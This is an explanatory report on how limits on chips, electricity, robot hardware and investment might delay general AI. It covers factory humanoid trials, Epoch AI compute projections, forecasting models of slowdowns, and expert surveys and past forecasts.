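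### Driverless taxis and other bounded tasks

Driverless taxis show how well machines can act when the task has clear boundaries. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other American cities. Its cars successfully perceive and move through their surroundings, often among people who behave unpredictably.

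Driving is easier to automate than housework in some respects. A self-driving car mainly has to control its speed and direction and avoid touching things, while a household robot has to touch them in thousands of different ways. The company operating the cars can map the streets in advance and decide where the cars drive. Laser sensors measure distances directly, so the car doesn't have to infer depth from camera images alone. When the right action is unclear, the car can often slow down or stop, and remote staff can advise it.

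Waymo succeeded with a system built for driving, so its success is weak evidence that a general-purpose model could do the same. Astra scored 80.8% on questions about driving scenes in Rasheed and colleagues' tests, while people scored 88.1%.

Other successful robots also work within narrow limits. Rivière and Denain report that robots already deliver food in several cities, carry goods through warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stores items, performs each operation at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and calls for help in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. In interviews, roboticists put the reliability of such warehouse systems above 99%.

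### Humanoid robots in factories

Humanoid robots have started regular factory work, mostly carrying parts. The figures below come from news reports and seem to originate with the companies involved.

| Robot and place | Work | Reported amount | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW in Spartanburg | Inserting sheet-metal parts | 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours | Not given |
| Kuavo, a Chinese bearing factory | Loading parts | Over 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours | Above 98% |
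| Humanoid's robot, Siemens in Germany | Moving containers | About 60 an hour for over 8 hours | Above 90% |
| Genie G2, a Chinese tablet factory | Checking tablets | 310 an hour over an 8-hour shift | Above 99.9% |

In the 11-month BMW trial, the robot did a single task in an area prepared for it, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. It handled about 72 parts an hour. There is no published human rate for the same job, so the trial is better evidence of the robot's endurance than of its productivity.

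City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that Kuavo robots take 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. At 37 seconds per part and a 98% success rate, a robot handles about 97 parts an hour and fails on about two of them. Laboratory training had not prepared the robots for oil stains, moving people and changing light, so the factory needed more rounds of training data.

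The reported 1,000 hours are surprisingly few for 15 robots over a year. If that is the total for all the robots, each one worked about 67 hours. If each robot worked 1,000 hours, the group spent 15 robot-minutes on each part. Either way, these robots were far from replacing 15 full-time workers.

Banker's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026) reports that the Siemens trial ran autonomously, but a success rate of just over 90% could still mean several failures an hour. The tablet factory's result is much better, and 24 Chasa's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника* describes the speed of its four robots as comparable to a person's. A single shift at 310 tablets an hour is about 2,500 tablets, which is enough to show a low error rate on that day but not over months of changing conditions.

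Manufacturers are planning many more of these robots. The British company Humanoid expects to place 1,000 to 2,000 at the German supplier Schaeffler by 2032, according to TimesLIVE's *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026). The first will start work between December 2026 and June 2027, with tasks that include handling boxes. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Shipments measure sales, though, so they include robots used in laboratories and dance shows as well as those on production lines.

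People disagree about how much these robots could add. Rivière and Denain describe one view, close to Dettmers's, that factories have already automated most repetitive physical work and that more dexterous robots would change little. The opposing view is that flexible robots could serve small factories that can't afford custom machinery. Kuavo's makers aim at this market because fixed arms are hard to adapt in factories that often switch products. But City News Service says humanoids are unlikely to do technical car-making jobs such as wiring, welding and painting for at least eight years.

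### Batteries, computers and delay

The energy and perception arguments both apply to a mobile robot, which has to carry its own power supply. Centrum.cz lists battery life and cooling among the open problems for humanoids. If a robot has a 2-kilowatt-hour battery and its motors draw 400 watts on average, the power used by its onboard computer has a large effect on how long it can work.

| Computer on board | Computer's power | Working time |
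|---|---|---|
| As efficient as a human brain | 20 W | 4.8 hours |
| Small robot computer | 100 W | 4.0 hours |
| High-end graphics card | 450 W | 2.4 hours |
| One NVIDIA B300 data-centre chip | 1,100 W | 1.3 hours |

The largest models need many data-centre chips, so a robot can't carry the hardware to run them. It can use them over a network, as some of the robots in Nguyen and colleagues' tests did, while others ran their policies on a laptop. Running a model remotely spares the robot the weight and battery drain, but the data centre still uses the electricity. An agent on a large model needed about 2.8 kilowatts in the earlier estimate, seven times as much as this robot's motors. That electricity is affordable at 28 cents an hour, so mobile robots are limited mainly by what they can carry and how fast they must respond.

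TurboVLA makes 32 predictions a second on one RTX 4090 graphics card, using less than a gigabyte of its memory. A glass that slips from a robot's hand falls about half a centimetre in the 31 milliseconds each prediction takes. If a remote model takes 200 milliseconds to receive a picture, calculate and reply, the glass falls 20 centimetres in that time. A glass dropped from one metre hits the floor in 0.45 seconds, well before a model that reasons for ten seconds can respond.

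Developers can divide the work between a small on-board policy that controls movements and a large remote model that chooses the next action. The robot company Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this kind of planning. The small policy still has to handle sudden surprises alone because it can't draw on the large model's better perception in time.

More efficient chips, smaller models and more memory on the robot would ease this conflict. City News Service cites a Counterpoint Research forecast that the market for memory chips in humanoids will grow about 20-fold in five years, which would add demand to a market already short of supply.

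Researchers can miss part of a robot's energy use if they measure only its motors. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator for industrial robots, reports the electricity the motors use per completed job but leaves out computing and sensing. For the example robot with a 450-watt graphics card, that method would leave out more than half of the electricity.

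## Forecasts of how far these limits delay general intelligence

Nobody can directly measure how long limits on chips, electricity and robots will delay AGI, because nobody knows when it would arrive without those limits. Forecasters instead project how fast computation can grow, model how slower growth would affect research, or ask experts for dates. Their estimates of the delay range from about one year to more than a decade. Much of the difference comes from disagreement about whether algorithms would keep improving if computing power grew more slowly.

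### Training runs in 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
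| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay in communication between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips. Its estimate of the power needed went as follows:

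1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts.
2. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger.
3. Better chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, 8-bit arithmetic by 2, and a training run three times as long by 3. Together that is a factor of 24.
4. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

The factor of 4 for better chips may be too high. It assumes gains of 28% a year, but the B300 improved on the H100 by only 13% a year at the same numerical precision. At that rate the factor would be about 2, and the run would need 11 gigawatts. Training in 4-bit arithmetic could make up the difference.

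Later projections are similar. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* found that the power demand of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. At that rate, the largest would need 9 gigawatts in 2030.

Construction has kept up with these projections so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the largest site, which had about one gigawatt in September 2026, would reach 6 gigawatts around the end of 2028. But the trend covers little more than two years, and progress comes in jumps. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to have much more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but expected one to have more than three times Colossus 2's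 computing power by January 2028.

A large site doesn't prove that anyone has trained a model at that scale. Epoch AI estimates that training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. As of July 2026, the largest training run it had identified was still Grok 4, from a year earlier, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold growth would have brought the largest run to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Developers publish so little that outsiders can't tell whether growth has slowed or larger runs have remained secret.

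### When growth might slow

Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argued in 2025 that the current pace of AI progress cannot last much beyond 2030, because it requires exponential growth in both investment and the number of researchers. He concluded that AI will probably either reach AGI by about 2030 or improve much more slowly afterwards, though he allowed for outcomes in between. If he is right, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year would be relatively high until about 2030 and much lower after that.

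Spending figures support his point about investment. Epoch AI reports that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking made up 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware grows 2.5-fold a year. If the American spending grew that fast for four more years while GDP stayed constant, it would reach 55% of GDP. Epoch AI also found in June 2026 that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was about to exceed the cash from their operations. They can borrow to cover the gap, but only while lenders expect a return.

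Large projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors won't risk a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will build in stages and wait to see whether each stage pays before they fund the next. As the stages get bigger, the wait grows:

| Investment in computing | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
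| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in the size of a computing cluster adds about a year to its lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

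The five-year figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so one extra year per step would add less than two years. Epoch AI gets five because it assumes the delays accumulate, and elsewhere in the same essay it puts the extra lead time at eight months per step. Builders can also move faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first Colossus in 122 days. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 it expected Hyperion to hold the world record for computing power in January 2028.

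The leading companies show little sign of the slowdown so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that computing spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Growth is slower across the industry as a whole, where the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found no statistically significant further slowdown since 2024.

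The leading companies can outgrow the industry only until they use most of its chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their share started at a quarter and their computing power grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in about three years.

Developers will also soon be unable to make training runs larger simply by letting them run for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of recent growth to longer runs and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. Without that third, growth would fall from 4.8-fold a year to about 2.8-fold. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, predicts a much sharper slowdown, with training computation growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, an increase like that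 of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

### The 100-gigawatt cluster

In Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objects to a much bolder forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the most advanced models would run on 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030, and thought about 1,200 new gas wells could fuel the 100-gigawatt cluster. He also expected AI to solve the remaining problems of robotics, after which robots would build factories that make more robots.

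Hossenfelder replies that a company can't make more of one advanced product without making more of all its components, each of which needs materials, transport, permits and people. The robot factories would need mines, for example, and the mines would need more robots. She thinks this expansion will take decades.

Hossenfelder is probably right to doubt that a 100-gigawatt cluster will exist by 2030. Even if the record for power at a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 10 gigawatts in mid-2029 and 100 gigawatts in 2032. This doesn't mean that AGI will be late, because nobody has shown that AGI needs 100 gigawatts. Hossenfelder expects AI to outsmart humans before long, but she doubts that it would then transform the physical economy within a few years.

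Genewein and colleagues are less definite about physical bottlenecks. They think growth might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that the current approach could just as easily reach its natural limits by then. They expect frictions to eventually turn exponential growth into an S-shaped curve, but don't say when.

Genewein and colleagues calculate that if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. A task that costs $1 billion now would then cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. A shortage of power would therefore delay new abilities more than it would delay the spread of existing ones. Genewein and colleagues make no forecast for robots.

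### A worked delay

If AGI needs a thousand times as much effective compute as today's best systems, the number of years needed is log(1,000) divided by the logarithm of the combined yearly growth factor.

| Scenario | Computation | Algorithms | Combined growth per year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | 5× | 3× | 15× | 2.6 years |
| Power limits slow computation | 2× | 3× | 6× | 3.9 years |
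| Slower experiments also slow algorithms | 2× | 1.5× | 3× | 6.3 years |
| Computation stops growing, algorithms are unaffected | 1× | 3× | 3× | 6.3 years |

Cutting the growth of computation from fivefold to twofold delays general intelligence by only 1.3 years if algorithms keep improving at the same rate. If algorithms also improve more slowly, the delay is 3.7 years, the same as if computation stopped growing entirely but algorithms were unaffected.

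The delay also depends on the thousandfold target, which is a guess. If AGI needed a millionfold increase, every time in the table would double, and the 3.7-year delay would become 7.5 years. If it needed only a tenfold increase, the delay would be little more than a year.

### Models of a slowdown

Researchers usually find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use this dependence to forecast AI progress in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI agents complete in 50% of attempts. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing power used for research and training also grew exponentially.

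In their model, the growth of the time horizon depends on the growth of training computation and the improvement of algorithms, which itself depends only on computation for experiments. Halving the growth rate of computation therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling would take 14 months instead of seven. In the worked example above, the same rule would slow the improvement of algorithms from threefold a year to 1.6-fold, and the thousandfold gain would take 5.9 years, close to the 6.3 years in the third scenario.

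Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress needed falls in the slow period. Both dates start from the seven-month doubling time, so a faster recent trend would bring them forward.

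Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training computation but share the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with computation at a similar rate in both families, which fits the theory. They did not test their assumption that better algorithms depend only on experiments. That assumption rules out an acceleration in which AI researchers improve algorithms without more chips.

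Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such an explosion could well happen despite a shortage of computing power. In other models, research depends on both people and chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress, so cutting it to a quarter would only halve the pace. More capable AI systems also make research more productive. The first half of the paper's capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. These figures come from the model's settings, which assume that computing power doubles every six months.

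The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. In an online discussion, one of the model's developers tested what would happen if computing power for training and experiments stopped growing. With one team member's settings, the model predicts automated coding in 2030. Stopping growth at the start of 2027 delays this to 2039, while stopping it at the start of 2029 delays it only to March 2031. The length of the delay therefore depends on how close AI already is to automating coding when growth stops.

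METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) already allows for slower growth in computing power. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The model, by its researcher Thomas Kwa, assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold, with the rate gradually falling to 1.25-fold by 2058. It also assumes that people do only the research tasks AI can't yet do, so once AI does 90% of the tasks, people can put ten times as much labour into each of the rest.

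In most runs of this model, automation makes up for the slower growth of computing power, and AI does 99% of AI research by 2032. The date moves beyond 2036 only if algorithms become much harder to improve and better models also automate few additional tasks. Kwa accepts that progress could also stall if computing power and the number of researchers both grow more slowly from about 2030 and nobody finds a new architecture or a new way to use resources. Todd expects a similar slowdown in resources, so the two disagree mainly about whether AI will automate enough research before then.

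Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and describes its settings as educated guesses. The model shows that slower growth in computing power doesn't necessarily mean a long delay, but it can't show that the delay will be short. None of these models covers robots, so they forecast only the automation of coding and research, which falls short of AGI if the definition includes physical work.

### How fast algorithms improve

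The models also differ in their estimates of how quickly algorithms improve today. The last column below shows how long a thousandfold gain would take if computation doubled each year and algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate.

| Source | Yearly gain | Basis | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues, lower figure | 3× | Image recognition and language models | 3.9 years |
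| Todd | 3.2× | Tenfold every two years | 3.7 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | Their model and tests of open models | 3.5 years |
| METR | 5× | Assumption | 3.0 years |
| Genewein and colleagues, higher figure | 6× | Recent models on many benchmarks | 2.8 years |

Doubling the estimated rate of algorithmic improvement from 3 to 6 brings the forecast forward by about a year, less than the 2.4-year delay if slower experiments halve the rate from 3 to 1.5. The forecast is therefore more sensitive to how strongly algorithmic progress depends on computing power than to how fast algorithms are improving now.

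Progress looks much faster when measured by price. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But prices also fall when chips improve or companies accept smaller profits, so multiplying this figure by hardware growth would count some of the progress twice.

### What experts expect

Surveys include considerations that the models leave out, but few of them separate electricity and robots from everything else. The largest comes from AI Impacts, a research group. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked about the same broad possibility in two ways:

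- When will machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047.
- When will it be possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers? The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year difference suggests that many researchers had no settled view. Both questions include physical work, so the difference doesn't show how much longer robots will take. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to consider what would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it. Their answers may leave out some delays from construction and permits.

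The Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives this century. That is three years later than the AI Impacts date for "every task", even though the Institute's date covers only non-physical occupations. The two surveys asked different people in different years, so comparing them can't show how physical work changes the forecast. That would require asking the same people about both definitions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the effect of robots separately, and removing that step would raise their probability of transformative AGI by 2043 from 0.40% to 0.67%.

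The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* reports a survey by AAAI, a leading association of AI researchers, in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AAAI didn't ask when AGI would arrive, although many people cite the result as evidence that it is far away. A respondent who doubted scaling could still expect a new method to produce AGI within a few years. The result also doesn't distinguish respondents who expect a shortage of electricity from those who think that current models are badly designed.

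### How earlier forecasts turned out

Warnings about how much electricity computers would use are older than modern AI. In *Forbes* in 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted that the internet economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade. By 2010 data centres used about 2%, and the total was still far below half when home and office computers were included. Equipment had become much more efficient, and demand had grown more slowly than they expected.

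Epoch AI's assumption about power growth seems to have been too low so far. In 2024, its central estimate was that American data centre capacity would grow by 15% a year. According to the IEA, these data centres used 22% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Consumption and capacity can grow at different rates, and one year is a short test, but there is no sign here that Epoch AI overestimated supply.

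Hossenfelder lists three failed predictions about AI. In 1960 Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human work within 20 years, in the 1970s Marvin Minsky thought human-level intelligence was a few years away, and in 1993 Vernor Vinge expected the technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress, within 30 years. She concludes that people in frontier research greatly overestimate how quickly the world can change. Her list includes only failures, though, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

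Some sceptics have been wrong too. In 2022 LeCun said that even a far larger language model would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 answered the question correctly within about a year. Some supporters of short timelines have also moved their forecasts later. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model predicts fully automated coding three to five years later than its previous model, largely because the team now expects AI to help less before coding is fully automated.

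Robots have often arrived later than forecast. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin. Waymo's public service did start in 2020, but only in part of Phoenix.

An AI Impacts survey from 2016 allows a fairer comparison, because the same group of researchers forecast both mental and physical tasks. They expected that by about 2026 AI would be able to write a high-school essay that would get good grades, and chatbots could do so by 2023. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. By 2026 robots could fold laundry, but usually much more slowly than people.
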